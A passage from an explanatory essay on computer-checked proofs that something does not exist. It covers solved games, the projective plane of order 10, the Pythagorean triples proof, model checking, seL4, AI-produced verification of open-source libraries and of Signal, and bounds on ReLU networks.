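The result depends on a computation that ran for most of 18 years. The team checked their results for consistency, and some parts have been independently verified. They also argue that a mistake 40 moves deep would almost certainly not change the result at the start, because its effect would have to carry through every level above. This probabilistic argument is a good reason to believe the result, but it is not a step in a proof. The complete tree would have filled tens of terabytes, so the team stored only about ten million positions from the top of it. The program recomputes the rest on request, at about two minutes per search. A sceptic therefore has to rerun most of the search, because there is no complete certificate to check.

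### Othello and some smaller games

Othello has about 10²⁸ positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that it too is a draw, by guessing the results of selected positions and then confirming the guesses. He listed the 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, counting mirror images and rotations as one, and had Edax, a strong Othello program, estimate who was ahead in each. From these he chose 2,587 positions such that, if his guesses about them were right, the game had to be a draw. To confirm the guesses, he solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, searching 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in all. A wrong guess could waste time but not make the result wrong, because more positions then had to be solved until the proof was complete.

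Much of this effort went into positions where one side was so far ahead that a human expert would have stopped playing. Takizawa concludes that a game isn't solved if positions are left out just because the estimated lead is large.

His proof assumes that his modified version of Edax searches correctly and that no hardware error affected the result. He concedes that he cannot entirely rule out processor and memory faults. Most of the machines had error-correcting memory, and he published the code and raw results so that others can recalculate any part of them.

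It is also a weak solution. His program never loses from the starting position, but if the opponent blunders, it may draw a game it could have won. Takizawa's *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) therefore defines an intermediate standard, which covers every position that can arise as long as at least one player makes no mistakes. He reached it for 6 × 6 Othello, and his method can also produce a certificate that others can check.

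Strong solutions are still feasible for smaller games. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) describes a complete look-up table for Connect Four, which people had believed infeasible. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) reports that a program checked all 15,765,750 possible deals of the card game in 92 minutes on 20 processor cores.

### Cases that look the same

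All these solutions save work by treating two games that reach the same position as one case. This is sound only if the earlier moves don't affect the rest of the game, and in Go they can. The Chinese rules forbid any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position, a rule called positional superko. A capture may therefore be legal in one game and illegal in another, even though the boards are identical.

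*Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) shows when a program can safely reuse a result. Suppose the program has proved that Black wins from some position, and it reaches the same position by another route. The main danger is that Black's winning line now includes an illegal move, one that repeats a board from the new route. If only White's moves would repeat such a board, White has fewer options and the proof stands. With this test and two further conditions, the program solved 5 × 5 Go in 16 minutes on six threads, where the previous best took over five hours. Kharma and Schintke also found the values of 23 more small boards under positional superko, 11 of which nobody had solved under any rules.

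Two of their results show how easily an exhaustive search can go wrong. Go programs often skip moves in which a player fills one of their own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive, because such moves never help under a simpler repetition rule. But under superko, Black's win on a board of 1 × 12 points depends on such a move, so a search that skipped it would miss the win. On the 4 × 7 board, earlier researchers using the simpler rule had found that Black wins by 28 points, the whole board, whereas under superko Black wins by only 12. The earlier proof was correct for the rules it assumed, but those rules were the wrong specification for a game under the Chinese rules.

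A finite check can also settle infinitely many cases if a general argument connects them. In the square game, two players claim cells of an n × n grid, and the first to hold all four corners of an upright square wins. Reid (2026), in *The square achievement game on n × n boards*, proved that the first player has a winning strategy exactly when n is at least 5. An exhaustive search shows that the first player has no winning strategy on boards up to 4 × 4. For 6 × 6 and above, Reid gives a single rule of play under which, from the fifth move of the game on, every move by the first player makes a threat that the opponent has to block. The opponent therefore has only two free choices, and a program can try every pair. Reid checked the rule this way on every board from 6 × 6 to 17 × 17 and on the 23 × 23 board, and proved that a game on any larger board plays out like one on the 23 × 23 board.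 The whole proof is written in Lean, a sensible precaution because an earlier search program for small boards had contained an error that its author corrected a year later.

### A plane that does not exist

Mathematicians use the same methods to look for objects. One object they have looked for is a projective plane of order 10. It would be like a deck of 111 cards, each showing 11 of 111 symbols, in which any two cards share exactly one symbol and any two symbols appear together on exactly one card. The symbols are the plane's points and the cards are its lines. A plane of order 2 has 7 points and 7 lines and is easy to draw. Planes exist for every order that is a prime or a power of a prime. A theorem from 1949 rules out some other orders, including 6, but not 10.

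There are too many decks to try them all, but most are copies of each other. Shuffling the cards or renaming the symbols does not change a deck's structure, and the number of ways to rename 111 symbols has 181 digits. A search only needs to examine one deck from each set of copies. Takizawa did the same with reflected and rotated boards, on a far smaller scale.

The second saving came from splitting the problem into cases. For any collection of cards, some set of symbols appears on an odd number of them. Mathematicians proved that, in any plane of order 10, the numbers of such sets with 12, 15 and 16 symbols determine how many there are of every other size. Searches between 1973 and 1986 showed that all three numbers are zero, which means that a plane would have exactly 24,675 sets with 19 symbols. A search that tried to complete the deck from every possible set of 19 symbols would therefore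 find a plane if one existed. Clement Lam, Larry Thiel and Stanley Swiercz ran that search on a Cray supercomputer and reported in *The Non-Existence of Finite Projective Planes of Order 10* (1989) that it had found no plane.

Lam later wrote that a machine of this type made an undetected error about once in a thousand hours, and the search had taken thousands of hours. He argued that this hardly mattered, since a plane would contain 24,675 of the sets and should have turned up in many branches of the search, not just one where an error occurred. This is a good answer to random faults, but it doesn't address a mistake in the program, which could affect every branch in the same way.

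In *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem* (2021), Curtis Bright and four colleagues translated the question into logical formulas and gave these to general-purpose solvers, which produced certificates that other programs could check. They confirmed that no such plane exists, and also found inconsistencies in both the 1989 search and an independent repeat of it from 2011. Both earlier searches had reached the right answer, but neither had left a record that anyone could use to verify it.

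### A proof of 200 terabytes

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. In the 1980s the mathematician Ronald Graham asked whether one could colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek answered no in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016). They showed that such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825. This settles the question, because a colouring of all the positive whole numbers would include such a colouring of the first 7,825.

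Those numbers have 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings. The two colours are interchangeable, so fixing the colour of one number halves the work, but following the consequences of each choice rules out far more colourings. Since 3, 4, 5 and 5, 12, 13 are both triples, if 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue, and if 12 is also blue, 13 must be red. One program chose the numbers whose colours would have the most consequences and split the problem into about a million cases. Another worked through each case, and when it reached a contradiction, it recorded the combination of colours responsible so that it never tried that combination again. This took about two days on 800 processor cores.

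The programs also wrote out a proof. The usual method of reasoning in such proofs is called resolution, and a small example shows how it works. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat each refuse to share a room with either of the others, and there are two rooms. Write a for "Ann is in the left room", and b and c likewise. Since Ann and Bob are in different rooms, we have "a or b" and "not a or not b", and the other two pairs give four more statements of this kind. Resolution takes two statements that disagree about one letter and joins what is left of them:

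1. "a or b" and "not b or not c" give "a or not c".
2. "a or not c" and "a or c" give "a".
3. In the same way, with left and right exchanged, two more steps give "not a".

The lines "a" and "not a" contradict each other, so no arrangement of the rooms works. Such a proof is a certificate, and a program can check it just by confirming that each line follows from earlier ones. For the triples, the checker also had to confirm that the million cases covered every possibility and that fixing one number's colour was valid.

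The proof for 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes. Heule, Kullmann and Marek published a compressed version of 68 gigabytes, from which anyone can reconstruct the full proof. A year later, in *Formally Proving the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Conjecture* (2017), Luís Cruz-Filipe and Peter Schneider-Kamp verified the proof with a checker that had itself been proved correct. They also proved that the formula used in the proof expresses Graham's question.

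### Why absence usually costs more

The colouring that works for 7,824 can be stored in one bit per number, or less than a kilobyte, and a laptop can check it against the list of triples in a moment. The proof that no colouring works for 7,825 is about 200 billion times the size of that colouring.

Computer scientists describe this difference with two classes of yes-or-no question. A question is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" has one. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the length and the time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. "Does this set of numbers have a colouring?" is in NP, because the colouring is the certificate. This contrast parallels the earlier one between Sigma-1 and Pi-1 claims, but here the domain is finite and the issue is how long the evidence is and how long it takes to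 check.

In large games, a winning strategy has to answer every move the opponent might make, so a proof that White can force a win may be as long as a proof that White can't.

Some absences do have short certificates. Suppose a wedding planner has a thousand guests, two rooms, and a list of pairs who must not share a room. If the list includes Ann with Bob, Bob with Cat, and Cat with Ann, these three guests prove that no arrangement exists, without anyone checking the other 997. The same is true of any ring of an odd number of guests in which no one can share a room with the next person. The guests have to alternate between the two rooms, so the last one ends up in the same room as the first. Mathematicians call such a ring an odd cycle and the arrangement a 2-colouring, and they have proved that whenever a 2-colouring is impossible, there is an odd cycle. So this question has short certificates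 for both answers. With three rooms, nobody knows of a type of short certificate that exists in every impossible case.

If there were one, NP and coNP would be the same class, because every question in NP can be translated into a question about three rooms. Most researchers believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also settle the most famous problem in the field, by showing that NP is not equal to P, the class of questions that a program can answer quickly without any help. A program that can answer a question quickly can answer both "yes" and "no", so if P equalled NP, NP would equal coNP.

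In November 2026 Anthropic released a Lean-checked proof that VP and VNP, two algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) why the result does not carry over to ordinary computation, and judged that P versus NP is still "far out of reach for man or machine". On 5 December, Go Check Yourself's online guide to open problems, *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026), still listed the questions connecting proof length to NP and coNP as open.

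One popular reason for expecting absence to be expensive has fallen. The exponential-time hypothesis held that any program for 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of conditions with three letters each, needs time that grows like 2ᶜⁿ for n letters and some fixed c above zero. As Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI disproved this in October with a program whose running time is roughly 2 to the power of

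n × (log log n) / √(log n)

apart from constant factors in the exponent. Such a program settles absence as well as presence, since it counts the solutions and may count none. But its running time still grows faster than any fixed power of n, and the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. For n = 7,825, with logarithms to base 2, it is still about 1, so the formula promises no saving on a problem the size of Graham's.

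Resolution, by contrast, has a proved lower bound. If n + 1 pigeons go into n holes, counting shows that some hole gets at least two. In *The Intractability of Resolution* (1985), Armin Haken translated the opposite claim, that every pigeon has a hole to itself, into logical statements. He proved that any refutation of them by resolution has at least cⁿ steps, for some fixed c greater than 1, however the cases are chosen or ordered. For 11 pigeons and 10 holes there are only 561 statements, but each additional pigeon and hole multiplies this lower bound by c.

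Haken's theorem applies to only one method of proof. Stephen Cook had shown in 1976 that if each step may also introduce a new letter as an abbreviation for a combination of old ones, the claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes, one to a hole, has a refutation whose length grows only as a fixed power of n. The abbreviations reduce the problem with n + 1 pigeons to the same problem with n, and this can be repeated until two pigeons and one hole remain. The format that Heule, Kullmann and Marek used for their 200-terabyte proof also allows such abbreviations, so Haken's bound does not rule out a much shorter proof for 7,825.

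## Model checking and verified software

Programs generate their states by rules, just as games generate their positions. Programmers can therefore use model checking, which searches every reachable state in a model of the program for one in which something has gone wrong. If the search finds none, they have proved that the error never happens; otherwise, it produces a path that leads to the bad state.

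### Two processes and a lock

Suppose two running programs, or processes, pay money into the same bank account. Each reads the balance, adds its payment and writes back the total. If both read the balance before either writes, one payment vanishes, so only one process at a time may be in this part of the code, the critical section. To arrange this, processes A and B share a lock, a single bit of memory that is either free or taken, and each follows the same instructions:

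1. Test the lock. If it is taken, test it again.
2. If it is free, set it to taken and enter the critical section.
3. On leaving, set the lock to free.

These look sensible, but the computer may switch from one process to the other at any moment, including between the test and the set. Four steps are then enough to let both processes in:

| Step | A | B | Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | outside | outside | free |
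| 1. A tests the lock | about to set it | outside | free |
| 2. B tests the lock | about to set it | about to set it | free |
| 3. A sets the lock and enters | inside | about to set it | taken |
| 4. B sets the lock and enters | inside | inside | taken |

At step 4, B relies on an out-of-date test. Testers could run this program for months without seeing the error, because it occurs only if B tests the lock in the tiny gap between A testing it and A setting it.

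Most processors have an instruction that tests a bit and sets it in a single step. If the processes use it, neither can ever be "about to set" the lock, and only three states are reachable:

- Both processes are outside and the lock is free.
- A is inside, B is outside and the lock is taken.
- B is inside, A is outside and the lock is taken.

From the first state, whichever process moves first takes the lock and enters. In either of the other states, the process outside has to wait because the lock is taken, and the process inside can only leave, which leads back to the first state. No step leads out of the list, and no state on it has both processes inside, so the list is an invariant. Somebody had to think of evenness to prove that the counter never shows 7, but a model checker finds an invariant just by listing the states the program can reach.

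The proof shows that A and B are never in the critical section together. It covers every order in which the computer can run their steps, for any length of time, so checking three states covers infinitely many runs. But the system model doesn't include a third program that writes to the lock by mistake, so the proof doesn't apply to a real computer that has one.

The specification also doesn't include the claim that B eventually gets in, and this lock doesn't satisfy it. A could leave and re-enter forever while B finds the lock taken at every test. Model checkers refute claims like this by finding a loop of reachable states that the system can repeat forever while a process never gets what it is waiting for.

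### The search

The basic algorithm keeps a record of the states it has found and a list of those it still has to examine:

1. Put the starting state in the record and on the list.
2. Take the oldest state off the list. If it is bad, stop and report the path that led to it.
3. Otherwise, work out every state that one step can lead to. Add any that are not yet in the record to both the record and the list.
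4. Go back to step 2. If the list is empty, report that no bad state is reachable.

The search always ends if there are finitely many states, because each state goes on the list at most once. On the faulty lock, it finds eight harmless states and then the one with both processes inside. It examines the oldest states first, so the path it reports is as short as possible, which helps the programmer fix the error.

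Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, independently developed model checking in the early 1980s. Once someone has written the system model and the specification, model checking needs no human insight. This made it attractive to chip designers, who can't recall a million processors as easily as a software company can send out an update.

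### State explosion

The number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the system, a problem researchers call state explosion. A memory of n bits has up to 2ⁿ states, so each extra bit can double the work. One kilobyte, or 8,192 bits, has up to about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states. Adding processes has a similar effect. When ten processes share the faulty lock, each can be in one of three positions and the lock can be free or taken, so there are 3¹⁰ × 2 = 118,098 combinations. Much of the research on model checking since the 1980s has been on ways to avoid listing the states one by one.

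One way is to describe whole sets of states with formulas. In a system of 100 bits, "the first bit is 0" describes 2⁹⁹ states in a few words. A symbolic model checker starts with a formula for the starting states, calculates a formula for everything reachable in one more step, and repeats this until no new states appear. *Symbolic Model Checking: 10²⁰ States and Beyond* (1990), by Jerry Burch and four colleagues, including Clarke, applied the method to a pipeline circuit, which processes data in stages like an assembly line. The number in the title is not far short of the number of positions in checkers. Schaeffer's team needed 18 years for checkers partly because no short formula describes the positions that White wins. Regular circuits often do have short formulas, but Randal Bryant proved that for circuits that multiply, the diagrams Burch and his colleagues used to store formulas grow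 exponentially with the number of bits, however the variables are ordered.

Another way is abstraction, which throws away details that don't matter to the specification. The counter that goes up by 2 or 6 has infinitely many states, but if we record only whether it is even or odd, it has two, and "odd" is unreachable. Every step of the real system corresponds to a step of the simplified one, so if the simplified system can't reach a bad state, the real one can't either.

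The reverse doesn't hold, since simplification can create paths that don't exist in the real system. Suppose we record only whether the counter is below 7, at 7 or above 7. Adding 2 to a number below 7 might give 7, so the checker reports a path to 7. It then replays this path on the real counter and finds that the last step would have to start from 5 or 1, but the counter is never at either number at that point. The checker adds a detail that rules out the false path, such as whether the number is even, and searches again. Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani used this cycle in Microsoft's SLAM project to check device drivers, the programs that operate printers, disks and other hardware. They checked, for example, that a driver never takes a lock it already holds.

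Symmetry helps when parts of a system are interchangeable. Since all ten processes follow the same instructions, the checker only has to track how many are outside, about to set the lock, and inside, not which ones. That reduces the 118,098 combinations to 132. Takizawa saved work for the same reason by treating reflected Othello boards as one board.

Engineers often combine these three methods, but on some systems all three fail. A program that scrambles its data thoroughly, as encryption does, may have no useful symmetry, no short description of its reachable states, and no detail that is safe to leave out.

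### Searching up to a bound

Bounded model checking searches only for paths of up to k steps, a limit the engineer chooses. In *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (1999), Armin Biere, Alessandro Cimatti, Clarke and Yunshan Zhu showed how to turn this search into one large logical formula. The formula has a separate copy of the system's bits for each moment from 0 to k. It requires that the first copy is a starting state, that each later copy follows from the one before it by a legal step, and that at least one copy is a bad state. A solver of the kind that settled the Pythagorean triples problem then looks for values that satisfy the formula. If it finds some, they describe a path to a bad state. If it proves there are none, no path of k steps or fewer leads to a bad state.

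On the faulty lock, with k = 3, the solver proves that the processes are never both inside within three steps. This proof of absence is correct, but the lock is still broken because the fourth step lets B in. Someone who reports the result as "the lock is safe" is treating a proof about runs of at most three steps as a proof about all runs.

A bounded search can still prove absence if the bound is known to be large enough. Every reachable state of the faulty lock is at most six steps from the start, so a search to depth six covers them all. In general, a shortest path never visits the same state twice, so a bound of N − 1 always suffices for a system with N states. But for a system of n bits this bound may be 2ⁿ − 1, which brings back the state explosion problem.

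The program itself sometimes provides a better bound. A program that reads a 16-digit card number goes through its reading loop 16 times, and a checker can confirm this by searching for a run that starts a seventeenth round. If none exists, a search of 16 rounds covers the whole loop. Induction can also remove the need for a bound. If every run begins with k good states, and any k good states in a row are always followed by another good state, then no run reaches a bad state. With k = 1, these are the conditions on an invariant.

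### Every real computer is finite

Turing's theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory, which no real machine has. A laptop has finitely many bits, so in principle the search above would visit all its reachable states and end with a correct answer. But undecidability still matters for real software, and checking whether a real program is safe is not always possible in practice.

The first conclusion is right in theory. A machine with n bits of memory and no outside input must either stop or repeat a state within 2ⁿ steps, and after a repeat it loops forever. Watching it for 2ⁿ steps therefore shows everything it will ever do. Outside input complicates this only slightly, because the search can try every possible input at each step.

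The second conclusion fails in practice because there are too many states to search. A supercomputer that had examined 10¹⁸ states a second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10³⁵ by now. That is enough to check every state of a 118-bit memory, which is just under 15 bytes. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more bits. The basic search also has to record the states it has found, and the world has nowhere near enough storage for that.

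The number of states can also make a proof look harder than it is. The counter has infinitely many states, but its value is even in all of them. People who prove things about whole programs look for invariants like this one, which cover every state at once.

### Proofs about whole programs

A short program shows how such proofs work. It copies a name, one letter at a time, into 64 slots of memory numbered 0 to 63. A counter i starts at 0. As long as i is less than 64 and letters remain, the program writes the next letter into slot i and adds 1 to i. We want to prove that the program never writes outside the 64 slots.

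The invariant is that i is between 0 and 64. This holds at the start. A round begins only if i is at most 63, so after the round i is at most 64, and the invariant still holds. Every write happens while i is between 0 and 63, so it stays inside the slots. This proof covers names of every length without testing any of them.

If the programmer forgets to check that i is less than 64, the proof fails at the step that used the check. That failure points to an attack in which someone enters a 65-letter name and the program writes the last letter into memory that belongs to something else. Programmers call this a buffer overflow, and attackers have used such errors for decades to take over computers.

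Real programs have thousands of loops, and the invariant of one often depends on those of many others. Until recently, specialists wrote these proofs by hand in languages such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. The best-known example is the proof of the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which parts of the machine. According to the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025), seL4 had 8,700 lines of C code as of 2009, and proving it correct had taken 200,000 lines of Isabelle and 20 person-years of work. That is about 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of C.

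Gerwin Klein and his colleagues reported the proof in 2009. It shows that the C code never does anything its specification forbids, whatever sequence of requests other programs send it. The code therefore never crashes or overflows a buffer. The proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler (which translates C into instructions for the processor) and about 600 lines written directly in those instructions were correct. Nearly half of the 20 person-years of work went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse.

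At that price, hardly anyone outside research used such proofs. Kleppmann's explanation is that for most systems, a proof costs more than the bugs it would prevent, and users bear much of the cost of those bugs anyway. He guessed that a few hundred people in the world knew how to write the proofs. In December 2025 he predicted that AI would make them vastly cheaper and fully automate them within a few years. He expected that people's main difficulty would then be stating what they wanted proved.

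### Crash-freedom in 123 libraries

Large results of this kind came within a year. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with Theorem, a formal verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A library is code that other programs use for tasks such as opening images or unpacking compressed files. An error in a popular library exposes every program that relies on it.

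The researchers took the specification for each library from its existing tests. All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds them huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watches for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes an arbitrary input to the library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the researchers turned the expected outcome of these tests into a property of the compiled program. The property is that for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error (such as a buffer overflow) or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition that the programmer wrote into the code and expects always to hold.

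OSS-Fuzz could show only that none of the inputs it tried crashed the code, whereas the new result covers every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so OSS-Fuzz could never have tried a noticeable share of them. The result is consistent with Dijkstra's remark about testing, because the researchers used a different method to answer the same question.

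Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, whose small central program, or kernel, checked them. They total 180 million lines (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), or about 750,000 for each of the 239 entry points. The work took a few weeks. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Where it patched bugs in a library, the proof covers the repaired version, and anyone still running the old one has no guarantee.

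The proofs also assume a system with a RISC-V processor, Linux and a fixed amount of memory. The program runs as a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time) and is static, meaning all the code it needs is in one file. Most users instead run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and with glibc, a standard library that the computer loads separately, as Anthropic acknowledges in a passage quoted in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026).

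The proofs are about compiled instructions, so nobody needs to trust the compiler, but those instructions change with the processor even when the source code is the same. Leip shows how large the difference can be using strcmp, a routine that compares two pieces of text. In musl, the simpler standard library that Anthropic and Theorem used, the RISC-V version has 14 instructions and 4 branches. The version that glibc selected for Leip's x86 processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps because it is heavily optimised for speed. Even a very simple program executes about ten times as many different instructions before its own code starts.

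Leip's team at the security firm Zellic, with its partner V12, began work on x86 in September 2026. By the end of October they had a machine-checked proof about a complete program linked with glibc, from when Linux starts it to when it exits. They proved that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. A run may still crash or get stuck during start-up, but the proof limits what it can do before then. They assume that the processor matches the one they developed on, that Linux never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it.

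Crash-freedom is a much weaker property than the one proved for seL4. For example, an image library that returned a blank picture for every file would be crash-free. The proofs also cover only the listed entry points, and another program may call the library in a way that no entry point does. For some targets Claude found no proof, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications so that others can try. A failed attempt doesn't show whether a program is safe, because the program may contain a bug or may be safe for a reason that Claude missed.

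### Signal's encryption

In November 2026 Google DeepMind proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). The protocol is the set of rules by which two phones agree on keys and encrypt messages. It protects conversations on the Signal messaging app, WhatsApp and Google Messages. The proofs apply to the unmodified code as compiled for AArch64 processors, the type found in most phones.

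One AI agent, guided by people, wrote the specifications in Lean. Other agents searched for proofs on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, although the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as "over three million". The proofs depend on about 26,000 unproved lines, which contain the specifications and describe what each processor instruction does. A mistake in those lines could make a proof worthless, but there are about 250 lines of proof for each unproved line.

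Chaudhuri and colleagues proved four properties, each of which denies something to an attacker:

- **Handshake secrecy:** an attacker who watches two people start a conversation can't learn the key they agree on.
- **Authentication:** an attacker can't pass off a message as coming from one of them.
- **Forward secrecy:** an attacker who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
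- **Post-compromise security:** after such a theft, the conversation becomes secret again once the two phones have exchanged fresh keys.

"No attacker can read the messages" is a negative claim about an open domain, since nobody has a list of everything attackers might do. Proving it requires defining "attacker", which the team did in two ways.

Symbolic proofs assume perfect cryptography, meaning that only the right key can decrypt a message. The attacker controls the network, so he can copy, block, reorder and forge messages, but he can't break the encryption or guess a key. This limits him to a short list of moves, and an invariant can cover every sequence of them. The proof can find errors in how the protocol uses encryption, but not weaknesses in the encryption itself, because the assumption rules them out.

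Computational proofs are more realistic. Here the attacker is any program with a feasible amount of computing time, and the encryption is a real calculation that a lucky guess might defeat. The argument is a reduction, as in the proof that nobody can sort all programs into safe and unsafe. If some program could break Signal's protocol with more than a negligible chance of success, one could turn it into a program that breaks one of the protocol's building blocks. Many people have tried and failed to break these building blocks, which gives cryptographers good reason to think they are secure, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that P is not equal to NP.

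EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers. The team proved only handshake secrecy against a future attacker with a quantum computer, and proved it only symbolically. Because this proof is symbolic, it assumes the strength of the new key-exchange methods that Signal's designers added to prevent such an attack.

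The verified program is also smaller than the app. It is a command-line program linked with libsignal that starts a session between two people and exchanges messages. The proof excludes key generation, and a predictable key would make all four properties useless. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) adds that the proof doesn't cover group chats, the Android and iOS apps, or side channels, which are leaks through things like timing and power consumption. The proof also doesn't cover WhatsApp, which has its own software.

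The team found no new flaws in the code they examined. That result is only as good as the specifications, because faulty code can meet a specification that is too weak. To test for this, they reintroduced two bugs, which Signal's developers had fixed long before, into copies of the program. For each copy they obtained a machine-checked proof that it violates one of the symbolic security theorems. This is stronger evidence than a failure to prove the theorem would have been, since AI agents can fail to prove true statements. According to the *Wired* article quoted in Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026), AlphaProof Code also correctly identified the old flaws. Still, two known bugs are a small sample, and the test can't reveal a kind of attack that the specifications leave out.

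### What proof costs now

The Signal work took four weeks. Even if all nine authors had worked on nothing else, that would be less than one person-year, compared with 20 for seL4, a small kernel verified in 2009. This comparison somewhat overstates the newer project's advantage, because it leaves out the years of research behind the AI and the cost of computing. The two projects also proved different properties, and lines of proof are a poor measure of difficulty because an AI agent has little reason to be brief. But these differences don't come close to explaining how one project could cover 123 libraries in a few weeks.

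People's work has shifted to what no checker can do, which is reading the specification and judging whether it means what users think it means. In the Signal project, the agents marked roughly 1% of the codebase for closer human review, as EconoTimes reports. Nobody had to read the remaining millions of lines of proof, because Lean's kernel had checked them. A checker can confirm that a program meets a specification of "secret", but it can't determine whether the specification left out group chats on purpose or by accident.

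Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library that its developers announced on 28 November, takes this division of labour further. Language models wrote all the code, for six processor families, and the proofs that it computes what the specifications require. The proofs also establish that the code runs in constant time, so an attacker can't learn a secret key by measuring how long a calculation takes. Timing leaks are among the side channels that the Signal proof left out, and the developers could rule them out by proof once they had written down how the instructions behave. The developers let the models optimise the code as aggressively as they like, because the proof will fail if a change breaks the code. Language models also drafted the specifications, but the developers checked those by hand.

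## Proofs about neural networks over a bounded range of inputs

Someone wrote every line of libsignal for a reason, and a proof can use that reason. A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called weights or parameters, come instead from training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody can tell what the network will do with a new input by reading the weights. But the weights stay fixed once training ends, so people can still prove things about the calculation.

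The usual claim is that for every input x in some region R, the output f(x) stays within a limit c:

∀x ∈ R: f(x) ≤ c

The region is typically defined by a lowest and a highest value for each input number. It contains far too many inputs to try, but it is a closed domain because those bounds determine which inputs belong to it. Stated as a negative, the claim is that no input in the region takes the output over its limit.

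### A network small enough to check by hand

A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and then applies a simple function to the total. One of the most common is ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the others alone. Take a network with two inputs, a and b, and the output

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

Suppose that a and b both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Can we prove that y is at most 0.5?

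The simplest method, interval bounds, carries the limits through the calculation one step at a time. Here a − b lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a) each lie between 0 and 0.2, and y is at most 0.4. This proves the claim for every input in the region without trying any of them.

It is also true that y is at most 0.3, but interval bounds don't prove it. For y to reach 0.4, both ReLUs would have to equal 0.2 at once, but a − b and b − a are never both positive. The method doesn't account for the two neurons sharing their inputs. It is sound, meaning it never proves a false claim, but incomplete, meaning it fails to prove some true ones.

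We can fix this by splitting the problem into two cases. If a is at least b, the second ReLU is 0 and the first is at most 0.2. If a is less than b, the first is 0 and the second is at most 0.2. Either way y is at most 0.2, which proves the claim. This method, called branch and bound, calculates a bound, splits the problem if the bound is too loose, and continues until every part meets the limit or one contains a counterexample.

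Better bounds can make a split unnecessary. Instead of two numbers, a tool can keep a straight-line formula for each neuron. When x = a − b lies between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(x) is at most 0.5x + 0.1, the line that joins the two ends of its graph, and ReLU(−x) is at most −0.5x + 0.1. Adding the two formulas cancels x, so ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 0.2. In larger networks these bounds are sometimes too loose as well, so the best tools combine them with splitting.

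If a and b range from 0 to 1, the claim that y is at most 0.5 becomes false, because a = 1 and b = 0 give y = 1. Narrowing a region therefore makes more claims true, and it also makes true claims easier to prove. If a lies between 0.55 and 0.6 and b between 0.4 and 0.45, then a − b is always positive, so the second ReLU is always 0 and y equals a − b. Interval bounds then give the exact range of y, which is 0.1 to 0.2. In a large network, a small enough region fixes most of the ReLUs in this way, and only the rest may need splitting.

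### Collision avoidance for aircraft

Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs 0, so a network with n of them may need up to 2ⁿ cases. Within one case the network is a linear formula, and standard methods settle the claim exactly, but there can be too many cases to check one by one. Before *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), tools built for this purpose could handle only very small networks, such as a single layer of 10 to 20 neurons. The program presented in *Reluplex* proved properties of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, each of which has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases in theory.

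The networks belonged to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and outputs one of five advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never does if the intruder is close and on a collision course.

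Their program extends the simplex method, which looks for numbers that satisfy a list of linear conditions by repairing one broken condition at a time. It treats a neuron's values before and after the ReLU as separate numbers, which may be temporarily inconsistent, and repairs the inconsistencies as it goes. It splits on a ReLU only when it has to. Many of the ReLUs did not matter to the claim being checked, so the program could ignore them.

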